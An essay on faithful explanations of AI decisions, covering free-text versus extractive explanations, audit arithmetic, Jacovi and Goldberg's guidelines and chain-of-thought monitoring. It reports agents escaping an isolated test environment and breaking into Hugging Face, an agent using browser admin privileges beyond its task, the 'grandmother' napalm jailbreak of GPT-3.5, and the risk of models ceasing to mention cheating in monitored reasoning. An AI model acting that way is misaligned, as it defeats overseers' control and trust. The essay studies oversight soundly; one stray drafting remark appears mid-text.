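# Faithful Explanations and the Verification of AI Decisions: Why Faithfulness Is Demanded and Why It Is Hard to Measure in Free Text

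## What explanations are and what people verify with them

A language model is a program that takes in a text and produces another text. It can output "Remove" or "Keep" when asked whether to delete a forum comment, or label a film review "positive" or "negative". People now use such models to moderate forums, screen résumés, grade students' work and help with medical decisions, and *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) argues that a human auditor should be able to review their outputs. The usual way to allow this is to ask the model for an explanation. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of methods for interpreting language models, defines such an explanation as any text that a system extracts or generates to justify its own prediction. This definition excludes a second model's comments on the first.

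It is easy to get a model to produce such a text. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) started from T5, a Google model that already turned input text into output text, and changed only its training examples, not its training objective. They put the word "explain" before each input and a reason after each label, so that for a review complaining about the acting the model had to produce "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The model learned to write the reason in the same way as it had learned to write the label, by predicting each next piece of text from the input and the text already written. More recent models don't need this training, and a user can ask for the explanation in the prompt.

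Nothing in that recipe ties the reason to the computation that produced "negative". Researchers therefore judge explanations on two separate properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, regardless of what the model did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many researchers conflated the two, often without saying which one they had evaluated.

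### Extractive and abstractive explanations

An extractive explanation consists of words or passages from the input, such as highlights or quotations. A model writes an abstractive explanation in its own words, and the two main kinds are free-text explanations and chains of thought. A free-text explanation briefly states in ordinary language why the model gave its answer. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Researchers introduced it mainly to raise accuracy on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, and its use as an explanation was a by-product.

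Elbakian and Carton illustrate the difference with an invented moderation case. Someone posts a comment praising the barbecue at a new restaurant, with a swear word before "great" for emphasis. The model wrongly decides to remove the comment. The free-text explanation is that the comment contains the swear word, "which is a personal attack". The chain of thought starts from the same claim, adds that the platform's rules forbid personal attacks, and concludes that the comment must be removed. The extractive explanation is just the quoted sentence about the barbecue.

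A moderator who reads only the free-text explanation has no reason to object, because the word does occur in the comment and people do use it to attack each other. The chain of thought is, if anything, harder to object to, because its rule is reasonable and its conclusion follows from the earlier steps. The mistake is in the first step, where the model misreads an enthusiastic adverb as an insult. The moderator can see this only from the surrounding words, which the extractive explanation quotes. Elbakian and Carton conclude that only the extractive explanation gives the moderator a basis for refuting the decision.

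The example slightly favors quotation. The comment is only one sentence long, so the "explanation" is the whole input, and a moderator with the comment on the screen could refute any of the three. The argument is stronger when the input is a clinical trial report or a long scientific article that the reviewer will not read in full. A quotation then directs the reviewer to a particular passage, while a summary in the model's words can make it harder to check what the passage says.

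Quotation also has a limitation, which Narang and colleagues had already pointed out. In the sentence "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" refers to the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters and seldom the reverse. The sentence doesn't state that reason, so no highlight can express it. Many decisions rest on such background knowledge or on combining several facts, and an explanation made only of quotations leaves out the part of them that a reader would want explained.

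Extractive and abstractive explanations differ in where their words come from. This difference doesn't determine whether they are faithful, because extracted words can be obtained in different ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes procedures that find important words by deleting or masking one input word at a time, running the model again, and recording how much its output changes. For a fact-checking question about the Rodney King riots, such a procedure might select "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A highlight obtained this way at least records something about the model's behaviour. When a user instead asks the model to quote its evidence, the model generates the quotation like any other text, and it may have produced its answer from a different passage.

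Elbakian and Carton go further, claiming that explanations obtained by prompting, whether quoted or composed, are "intrinsically unfaithful" because the model merely generates them next to the label. That seems too strong, since an explanation may be accurate even if nothing forces it to be. Jacovi and Goldberg make a more careful claim about systems in which an extra component, trained on human-written explanations, produces the text. They write that plausibility dominates in these systems and that there is "no faithfulness guarantee".

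### The order of answer and explanation

Whether an explanation could have influenced the answer depends first of all on the order in which the model produces them. Here *x* is the input, *y* is the answer, *z* is the explanation, and p(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to an answer given the input.

In the order answer then explanation, the model draws *y* from p(*y* | *x*) and afterwards draws *z* from p(*z* | *x*, *y*). The answer was complete before the first word of the explanation existed. Stop the model after the answer and the answer stays the same. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on models that explain their answers about images and text, concludes that the structure of such a system does not guarantee faithfulness. (It does not rule faithfulness out either, since a report written after the event can be correct.)

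One possible remedy is to generate the explanation before the answer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis on explanations in ordinary language, proposes this for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A first model reads the two sentences and writes an explanation. A second model predicts the label from the explanation alone, p(*y* | *z*), so any information it uses about the sentences must come from the explanation. However, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* reports that on a newer dataset of commonsense questions, with more possible answers, this method significantly lowered both accuracy and explanation quality compared with a model that learned to produce answers and explanations jointly.

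Having one model write an explanation and a second model predict the answer from it also has a flaw, which *NILE* (2020) identifies. To explain the correct answer, the first model must already have worked out what it is. If its explanation reads "a man who is playing the guitar is not asleep", the second model can easily read off the label "contradiction". The first model made the real decision before or while it wrote, so the explanation is no better evidence about that decision than one written afterwards. *NILE* instead proposes a system that writes explanations for particular labels and makes its final decision from those. Critics and defenders of the method seem to agree that putting the explanation first links it to the answer but leaves open how the model came to write it.

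I would remove the appeal to "critics and defenders" from that last sentence, because I had no source for it and the point follows from the design alone.

A chain of thought also comes before the answer, but the model still sees the input when it answers. It draws its reasoning *r* from p(*r* | *x*) and then its answer *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *r*). The answer may depend on the reasoning, on the input directly, or on both, and the formula does not specify which. Authors disagree about whether to call this "explain-then-predict". *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* reserves the term for systems whose answer depends on the explanation alone, while Sun also applies it to systems that still see the input.

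Models that give their reasoning before their decision are in practical use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that label content under a policy the developer supplies and provide their full chain of thought. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* says this lets developers see how the model reached each decision. That is a claim that the reasoning is faithful, and the fact that the reasoning comes first does not establish it.

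In the remaining arrangement, a single model is trained to produce both the answer and the explanation, from p(*y*, *z* | *x*). It still generates the text piece by piece, and in the system of Narang and colleagues the label comes first. Sun notes that this coupling can make answers and explanations more consistent with each other, though the two can agree without either showing how the model produced the other.

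A network can produce a fluent explanation through a different computation from the one that produced its decision. Suppose that most reviews of one director's films in the training data were negative, and that the network has learned this pattern. When it processes a new review, the director's name tips the label to "negative". The explanations in its training data came from people who pointed to whatever in a review supported the label and who knew nothing of the network's internals. The most probable explanation is therefore a complaint from the review, say about the acting, even though the director's name determined the label. Training does not correct this, because it rewards resemblance to the human explanations.

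Human raters would not catch it either. Narang and colleagues showed crowd workers the input, the label and the explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the label, which measures plausibility. Bad acting supports the label "negative", so the explanation would pass.

### Verifying the answer and verifying the reasoning

Elbakian and Carton want auditors to look for mistakes, bias, and the use of spurious evidence. This involves two different tasks, verifying the answer (whether a particular output is correct) and verifying the reasoning (whether the model reached that output on acceptable grounds).

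A hypothetical hospital uses a model to screen applications for a nursing post that requires a licence. The model rejects an applicant who has no licence and gives that as the reason. The rejection is correct, and a reviewer can confirm it in a minute by looking at the application. But suppose the model rejected her because of her foreign surname, and would have done so even if she had a licence. The explanation would then state a true fact about the applicant but misstate why the model rejected her.

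The falsehood does no harm to a reviewer who wants to know whether this rejection was right, because the explanation cited a checkable fact that settled the matter. But the same explanation misleads a reviewer who wants to know whether the hospital is discriminating. Checking licences will not reveal that problem, which will come to light, if at all, when the model turns down a licensed applicant with a similar name.

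A model can also reach a wrong answer on acceptable grounds. A fact-checking model, for example, may rely on the same report that a careful person would have consulted, and give a wrong verdict because the report contains an error.

The idea that explanations help with the first job rests on an assumption that Elbakian and Carton state explicitly, that people catch a mistake more easily in an explanation than in the bare answer. People usually check the explanation against the source material. In a user study of AI-supported fact-checking reported by Sun, participants generally considered the input evidence the most reliable source for validating the model's verdicts.

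The second job has no such source to consult. A reviewer can look up a licence, but researchers have to infer what led the model to its answer through indirect tests. If an explanation highlights words in the input, they can delete those words and see whether the answer changes. They can't do this with an explanation the model composes, because its text is not part of the input. It is still unsettled which kind of verification needs a faithful explanation, and whether anyone can measure faithfulness when the model has written the explanation in its own words.

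## The case that verification requires faithful explanations

An auditor who checks a decision through its explanation first judges whether the reasons in the explanation are acceptable. She then applies that judgement to the decision, distrusting it if the reasons are bad and letting it stand if they are good. Elbakian and Carton describe this last step as propagating mistakes "upward", from the explanation to the prediction.

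Reading and judging an explanation concern only the text. The last step is a conclusion about the model, and it holds only if the text and the decision are connected. The auditor of the nursing application reads the explanation correctly, and she is right that a missing licence is a good reason to reject a nurse. But she is wrong to conclude that the model rejected the applicant for that reason, because it did so on the basis of the foreign surname. She needed an explanation that would have been different if the model had decided on different grounds, which is, at least roughly, a faithful explanation. Elbakian and Carton accept this argument in a single sentence, writing that this use of explanations "requires explanations to be faithful", and add that faithfulness is difficult to measure when the explanation is abstractive.

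The argument also needs Elbakian and Carton's assumption that people spot errors more easily in an explanation than in the bare answer, which faithfulness doesn't guarantee. A complete printout of the numbers a network computed to reach "reject" would be perfectly faithful, but no auditor would find the surname in it. For readable explanations, the assumption is plausible when the auditor is verifying the reasoning, because the word "reject" alone gives no grounds. It is less certain when she is verifying the answer, because a well-written explanation can make an error harder to see. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own outputs, cites work by Si and colleagues warning that users may over-rely on chains of thought even when these are incorrect.

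### What an auditor learns from silence

An explanation can be more or less closely connected to the decision it explains, and the degree of connection matters. Suppose the hospital's model has rejected 1,000 applicants, 100 of them because of their surnames. The auditor doesn't know which 100. She reads every explanation and notes whether it gives the surname as a reason.

Suppose first that the explanations mention the surname in 80% of the cases where it was decisive, and in 5% of the others. The auditor finds 125 mentions, of which 80 are correct and 45 are false alarms. A mention therefore raises the probability that the surname decided the case from 10% to 64%. The surname decided only 20 of the 875 cases whose explanations don't mention it, so the lack of a mention lowers the probability to about 2%.

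If the explanations instead mention the surname in only 25% of the cases where it was decisive, 930 explanations omit it. The surname decided 75 of those cases, or about 8%, while the auditor's estimate before reading any explanations was 10%. If explanations mention the surname 5% of the time whether or not it was decisive, reading them doesn't help her tell which cases it decided.

| Mention rate when the surname decided | Mention rate otherwise | Probability after a mention | Probability after silence |
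|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | about 2% |
| 25% | 5% | about 36% | about 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

If explanations mention a factor at rate *a* when it was decisive and at rate *b* when it was not, a mention multiplies the odds that the factor was decisive by *a*/*b*, and an omission multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). With *a* at 25% and *b* at 5%, a mention multiplies the odds by five, while an omission multiplies them by about 0.79. Rather unfaithful explanations can therefore help an auditor find some bad decisions, but they are almost worthless for clearing the rest. Most of an audit consists of clearing decisions. An auditor who reports that she found no discrimination is relying on explanations that omit the factor, so her report means little unless omissions are informative.

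Longer explanations do not solve this problem. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that an explanation that repeats the whole input always mentions the factor that mattered. It also mentions every factor that didn't, so both rates are 100% and the auditor again learns nothing. They conclude that an explanation is useful only if it mentions what influenced the prediction and leaves out what did not.

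The auditor also has to know how faithful the explanations are. Suppose she wants to estimate how often the surname decides a case, and that the 25% rate holds. She counts 70 mentions in 1,000 explanations. If she wrongly believes that the explanations mention the surname in 80% of the cases where it was decisive, she will calculate that it decided about 27 rejections, when it actually decided 100. This is why people who accept the argument soon ask how to measure faithfulness.

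The mention rate may be low for the factors an auditor cares about. Developers train language models on human writing, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust them towards responses that human raters score highly. The raters can't see the computation, so they reward explanations that sound coherent. Agarwal and colleagues regard this as effectively training for plausibility. They hypothesize that it could work against faithfulness, but report no experiment. If they are right, explanations probably become less faithful about some factors than others. A rater might reward an explanation that cites a missing licence, but would be unlikely to reward one that cites a foreign surname. Explanations could then be faithful about most factors but omit the forbidden ones, and a good average faithfulness score would hide these omissions.

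### Decisions that nobody can look up

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for faithfulness with the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether an offender will commit another crime, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that the faithfulness of this explanation "carries legal consequences", so one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

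When neither explanation is faithful, a convincing one is worse than an unconvincing one. A judge who finds an explanation absurd will probably give the prediction less weight. If she finds it convincing, she may lengthen a sentence on grounds that played no part in the prediction, and the defendant's lawyer will spend the hearing contesting those grounds. Training or experience may not protect her, since Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts put too much trust in the faithfulness of explanations.

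Agarwal and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example from medicine. A language model trained on old medical records predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and explains that it relied on the white blood cell count and serotonin level. The physician finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction, but the model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the weekday of the appointment.

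The argument is stronger in both of these cases than in the unlicensed nurse case, because no fact in the explanation settles whether the answer is correct. A blood count doesn't show whether someone will develop epilepsy, and nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. The physician can confirm the count and still have to trust how the model weighed it. If the model never weighed it, she has confirmed a fact that played no part in the model's prediction. When reviewers can't verify the answer before the decision is due, they can do little besides verify the reasoning, so the demand for faithfulness is hard to avoid.

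Agarwal and colleagues conclude that high-stakes uses in health care, finance and law need faithful explanations even when people find them implausible. With a faithful explanation, a clinician who disagrees with a model's recommendation could see which features the model used and decide whether they make medical sense.

Agarwal and colleagues also give an example with real outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Asked how to make napalm, the model refused, and its explanation listed "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. When a second prompt asked it to play the user's late grandmother, who had worked in a napalm factory, it complied. They infer that the word "napalm" had not been the basis of the refusal. That doesn't quite follow, since the word may have prompted the refusal and the grandmother story may have outweighed it in the second prompt. But anyone who had read the first explanation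 as a description of the model's safeguards would have been badly misled.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that explanations could be a "channel for oversight", which people could scan for racial or gender bias, deception, or power-seeking, provided they first ensure that the explanations are faithful. This proposal extends the argument from single decisions to the general conduct of an AI system. Developers have since begun to work in much this way.

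### Monitoring chains of thought

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks by running programs and using other software. Agents write far more than people can read, so developers have other models read their chains of thought and flag anything that looks wrong, such as an intention to cheat. In this practice, called chain-of-thought monitoring, the monitor does the auditor's job.

OpenAI expanded the practice after an incident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, its agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the testing. Its August 2026 technical report on the incident describes monitors that examine "available reasoning, tool actions, and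 sequences of activity" for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or sabotage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

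OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. Diario TI points out that this is the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. Even if it is accurate, the replay can't show how much the chains of thought contributed, because the monitors also read the agents' actions, and a log of commands records what an agent did whether or not its reasoning is faithful.

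The reasoning matters more when OpenAI wants to know why an agent did something, or how often agents behave in a certain way. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a test website that had no option to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator privileges, and used them to change the time. OpenAI then reviewed chains of thought for related behaviour, and reports that such probing became more frequent over the course of one training run. This count has the same weakness as the auditor's count of surnames. An increase in the count shows an increase in the behaviour only if agents write down a constant share of it in their reasoning, and a decrease could simply mean that they had stopped writing it down.

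OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it. Monitorability is a narrower requirement than faithfulness, because a chain of thought could misreport how the model did its arithmetic and still reveal every attempt to cheat. The monitor needs a high mention rate for the forbidden factor, so that it can treat the absence of a mention as evidence that the model didn't use that factor.

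OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI presents this as an aspiration. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of such cases, but forecasts that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. The forecast is based on two proxies that the paper describes as imperfect.

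One of OpenAI's proposed guidelines, reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, addresses the worry about training for plausibility. It recommends that the automated graders which score a model's work in training should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If the score depended on how the reasoning reads, training would favour reasoning that reads well, and a model might keep cheating but stop mentioning it in its chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* confirms that graders did see chains of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, though the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's own analysis of the consequences.

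OpenAI also guards against uninformative silence elsewhere in its system. Its first layer of monitoring uses lightweight classifiers to examine the network's internal activity, and OpenAI is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore sends a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag to a more thorough reviewer, Diario TI reports. A hospital auditor could likewise check a random sample of her silent explanations if she had another way to investigate them. OpenAI's second reviewer is only partly independent, since it relies on both the agents' actions and the chain of thought itself.

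### How far the argument reaches

The argument shows that auditors who use an explanation to learn how a model reached its decision need that explanation to be faithful, but not that a faithful explanation is enough to verify the decision. The fact-checking model that relied on an erroneous report could describe its reasoning with perfect accuracy, and an auditor who trusted the same report would still approve the wrong verdict.

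Not every check needs a faithful explanation, as the case of the unlicensed nurse showed. Elbakian and Carton are more interested in whether a correct explanation indicates a correct prediction, which they call "external faithfulness", than in what the explanation reveals about the model. Agarwal and colleagues insist on faithfulness in medicine, but they also describe a student who asks a model for 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. If the model has memorised the answer, a faithful explanation would have to report that, and the student would learn nothing. It is more useful to show her that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, which she can check herself.

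Even an auditor who wants to verify the reasoning can sometimes do so without an explanation. The hospital could resubmit each rejected application under a different surname and see whether the model's answer changes, which would expose the discrimination. But somebody has to suspect the surname before running the test, and few physicians would think to test whether an epilepsy prediction depends on the day of the week. A faithful explanation could reveal such a dependence even if nobody suspected it.

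## Jacovi and Goldberg's account of faithfulness

Much of the later work on faithfulness uses the definition from Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper. They call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They offer this as an intuition and complain that the field has no consistent formal definition. Researchers had called roughly the same property fidelity, accountability, trustworthiness or descriptive accuracy, and had often tested it in ways unique to each paper.

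The paper is an opinion piece and reports no experiments. Most of the methods it discusses produce highlights or heatmaps, which give each word of the input a score for its supposed importance. Only some of its advice applies to explanations that a model writes.

### Rules for evaluating faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg propose five guidelines. The simplest is that researchers should state whether they are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility. Otherwise a reader who sees a good score can't tell whether the explanations described the model or merely convinced people.

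Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality. If people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they wouldn't need the explanation. Raters can only judge plausibility, which is whether the explanation sounds right. For similar reasons, nobody can collect a reliable set of human-labelled faithful explanations to train on. The argument is slightly overstated, because someone who deliberately trained a model to reject foreign surnames would know one fact about its reasoning and could check explanations against it. But it rules out judging faithfulness from the text alone. *Mind the Gap*, a study of language models' explanations of their own outputs, found that these explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision processes, a problem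 that good ratings would have hidden.

Another guideline is that faithfulness should not be evaluated against gold labels, the answers or highlights that human annotators have marked as correct. Wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and annotators mark what the model should have used. For example, if a network labels a film review "negative" because of the director's name, a faithful highlight would show the name, but it would score zero against annotators who had marked the complaint about the acting. Elbakian and Carton compare models' quotations with human-annotated evidence, which is reasonable for what they call external faithfulness. However, they also write that extractive explanations are "easier to assess for correctness (and thus faithfulness)", and this guideline forbids inferring faithfulness from correctness.

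Some designers claim that their models are "inherently interpretable", so that their explanations are guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg say researchers should test these explanations as strictly as any others. Their example is attention, a mechanism that gives some words more weight than others when a network processes a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. The same caution applies to a chain of thought.

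The last guideline is that researchers should not infer faithfulness from how well people perform with explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg support it with a thought experiment about a system that shows a heat-map with every answer. When the answer is correct, the system highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the model gets 80 out of 100 right. A user who accepts every answer is right 80 times. If she instead reverses the answer whenever the heat-map highlights punctuation, she is right all 100 times. Yet she cannot learn from the heat-maps which words the model relied on, because the system chose what to highlight at random.

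The user benefits because the explanations look better when the model is right. Any such correlation will improve her performance, however little the explanations have to do with the model's reasoning. The heat-map works as a confidence signal, and a green or red light would have served her equally well. It is excellent for verifying the answer but useless for verifying the reasoning. The example is extreme, but a milder version could easily arise with free text. If a model writes more coherent explanations for questions it is more likely to answer correctly, users who trust coherent explanations will make better decisions even if none of the explanations is faithful.

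### Three assumptions behind the tests

Since researchers can't observe a network's reasoning directly, every test needs a substitute for it. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the existing tests. They present these as the research community's working definitions and leave discussing their merits to later work. They write that they "do not necessarily endorse" the third.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed how to construct such cases for attention by training models that mimic another model's predictions but yield different explanations.

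It also follows that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Suppose someone explains the hospital's screening model with the rule "reject applicants without a licence". Applied to 100 past applications, the rule agrees with the model on 90 but accepts ten licensed applicants whom the model rejected. The rule doesn't describe how the model handled those ten. Researchers call the rate of agreement, here 90%, fidelity. If a computer can't run the explanation, they can ask people to predict the model's output from it, which tests simulatability.

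The model assumption fails for very simple programs. One program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both output 5,050, and their outputs also match for every other upper limit. A method that described the first as repeated addition and the second as a multiplication would be right about both, but it would count as unfaithful under the assumption.

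The prediction assumption is that a given model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs that have similar outputs. For example, if a user replaces "film" with "movie" in a negative review and the highlight moves from "terrible" to "the" while the label stays the same, there is reason to suspect that the highlight is unfaithful.

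But similar cases can have different reasons. A screening program might first reject anyone without a licence, and then anyone with less than three years' experience. Suppose two applicants both have two years' experience and differ only in that one has a licence. The program rejects the unlicensed applicant for the missing licence and the other for inexperience. A faithful method has to explain the two rejections differently, but a method that gave "no licence" for both would pass the test despite being wrong about the licensed applicant.

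Jacovi and Goldberg note that, under the prediction assumption, a few counterexamples can disprove faithfulness, but proving it would require testing a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. The assumption is also awkward to apply to language. Researchers can brighten an image slightly, but words don't allow such small changes, and adding "not" may reverse a sentence's meaning.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If it holds, a heat-map can be faithful under certain circumstances. Suppose a model scores reviews by adding up a number for each word, with −3 for "terrible" and +1 for "charming". A review with both words scores −2, and the model labels it "negative". A heat-map showing those two numbers would fully explain the decision.

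Suppose the model outputs "negative" if a review contains "terrible" or "awful", and one review contains both. Deleting either word leaves the answer unchanged, so each looks unimportant, although together they determine the answer. No pair of independent scores can represent this. Tests that delete highlighted words and check whether the answer changes rely on the linearity assumption, so they can go wrong in cases like this.

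The linearity assumption applies only to explanations that score parts of the input, so a test of free-text explanations has to rely on one of the other two assumptions or introduce a new one.

### From a yes-or-no standard to a graded one

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was unfaithful, by finding a case where it violated one. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because they expect every method to fail. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information. By the pigeonhole principle, they argue, the explanation and the reasoning must differ on some inputs.

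According to the pigeonhole principle, if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Suppose a network can reach the output "reject" through 1,000 computations, but the method can produce only 50 explanations. At least one explanation must then serve for 20 or more of the computations. Jacovi and Goldberg, who call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", add a practical reason for pessimism. Neural networks often behave strangely on slightly altered inputs. Nobody knows which of their decisions correspond to concepts that people could read, so researchers can't dismiss the errors in an explanation as negligible.

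Jacovi and Goldberg want a graded standard that would let researchers say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. They suggest measuring faithfulness separately for each model and task, since a method may work for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but fail for question answering. They also suggest measuring it separately for different regions of the input space, such as groups of similar inputs or even single inputs. A method that is unreliable in general might still be usable where it has proved reliable.

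The choice between these two matters a great deal to an auditor. Suppose the auditor is investigating how the hospital's model treats applicants with foreign surnames. A rule meant to explain the model agrees with it on 891 of 900 applicants with local surnames, but on only 60 of 100 with foreign ones. The rule's fidelity for the task as a whole is about 95%, which seems sufficient. Measured by region, it is 99% for applicants with local surnames and 60% for those with foreign ones.

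The idea of grading faithfulness is also ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for criteria that measure "the extent and likelihood" of faithfulness, which are two different quantities. A score of 80% could mean that every explanation is mostly accurate, or that four in five are entirely accurate and the fifth is entirely wrong. A judge deciding one defendant's case would want to know which, because in the second case the explanation she was given could be entirely wrong.

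### Incomplete explanations and false ones

The pigeonhole argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Jacovi and Goldberg draw. Twenty computations may share one explanation that is true of them all. "The model rejected her because she had no licence" could be true whether the network relied on an empty field in the application form or a remark in the cover letter. The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't say which. It would be false for some of the twenty only if it added a detail that didn't apply to them, such as that the network relied on the empty field.

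Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) had already separated these two properties in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, using terms from formal logic. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation describes. A music recommender's explanation is less complete if it shows a user only some of the similar listeners whose tastes the system used, and less sound if it describes a simpler model than the one the system uses.

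Simplifying in this second way does make an explanation false as well as incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues built a recommender that chose songs with an ensemble of 100 decision trees. For their least sound explanations, they trained a tree with a single question to imitate the ensemble, and presented that question as the reason for each recommendation, though the ensemble had not decided by that one question. The argument for inevitable failure is therefore reasonable for methods that explain a complicated model through a simpler one, but it doesn't apply to an explanation that only leaves things out.

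Omissions still have drawbacks. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness did more than soundness to help people understand the recommender, though their study had only 17 participants in four groups. An omission can also make an explanation false if the explanation implies that it lists everything of a certain kind.

American credit law has a precise version of this. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites the official interpretation of the rules, under which the lender must include every principal reason but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

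Free-text explanations seldom come with such rules. A reader would usually take "Rejected because she has no licence" to mean that the lack of a licence was the main reason. The statement is false if the surname alone decided the case, but arguably just incomplete if both contributed.

Researchers disagree about whether to call a chain of thought unfaithful when it omits causally relevant information. *Thought Branches* (2025) does. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They argue that a language model's computation is spread across a large network, so any readable account of it must compress and select. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deceptive outputs, distinguishes fabricated reasoning from omitted reasoning.

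The separation is sound, but it doesn't help the auditor much, because she can't clear a decision when its explanation leaves out a decisive factor, whatever she calls the omission. A graded standard would be more useful to her if it scored separately whether explanations are true and whether they mention the decisive factors.

### What the definition leaves open

Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them, but they don't answer. The two summing programs produce the same outputs by different arithmetic, and even the same program runs differently on two kinds of processor. So an explanation can be accurate only at some level of description, and the definition doesn't specify one. It also leaves open how faithful an explanation must be to count as "sufficiently faithful", which probably has to depend on the use.

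Shanklin and colleagues trace many disagreements between tests to this vagueness. They analysed eight criteria for highlights and importance scores, and proved that any two of three common ones can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because accuracy requires a definite claim, and a highlight doesn't come with one. In the review that contains both "terrible" and "awful", a highlight on "terrible" is accurate if it means that this word was enough for the label, but inaccurate if it means that the label depended on the word. Their analysis doesn't cover free text, but the word "because" can be read in the same two ways.

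In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), Jacovi and Goldberg themselves called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They examined systems in which one component, the selector, picks words from the input and another, the predictor, sees only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input.

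Even with that guarantee, the selector could highlight words near the beginning of a text for one label and near the end for another, and the predictor could infer the label from the position and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it was possible in practice, they trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decisions from the pattern of highlighted positions alone. For a system called FRESH, the classifier was right about 35% of the time on a news dataset where chance was 25%, and 11% on another where chance was 5%. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the pattern.

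The selector could also make the decision itself. In their invented example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. The selector chooses "negative" because of the word "Iran", then passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The highlight accurately shows the predictor's input but hides the reason for the decision.

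Jacovi and Goldberg therefore redefine a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes causal information about the decision. They also require alignment, meaning that the explanation must work the way people assume it does. For example, a reader may take highlighted text to be a summary the model made before deciding, or evidence it gathered afterwards, and each interpretation calls for a different system.

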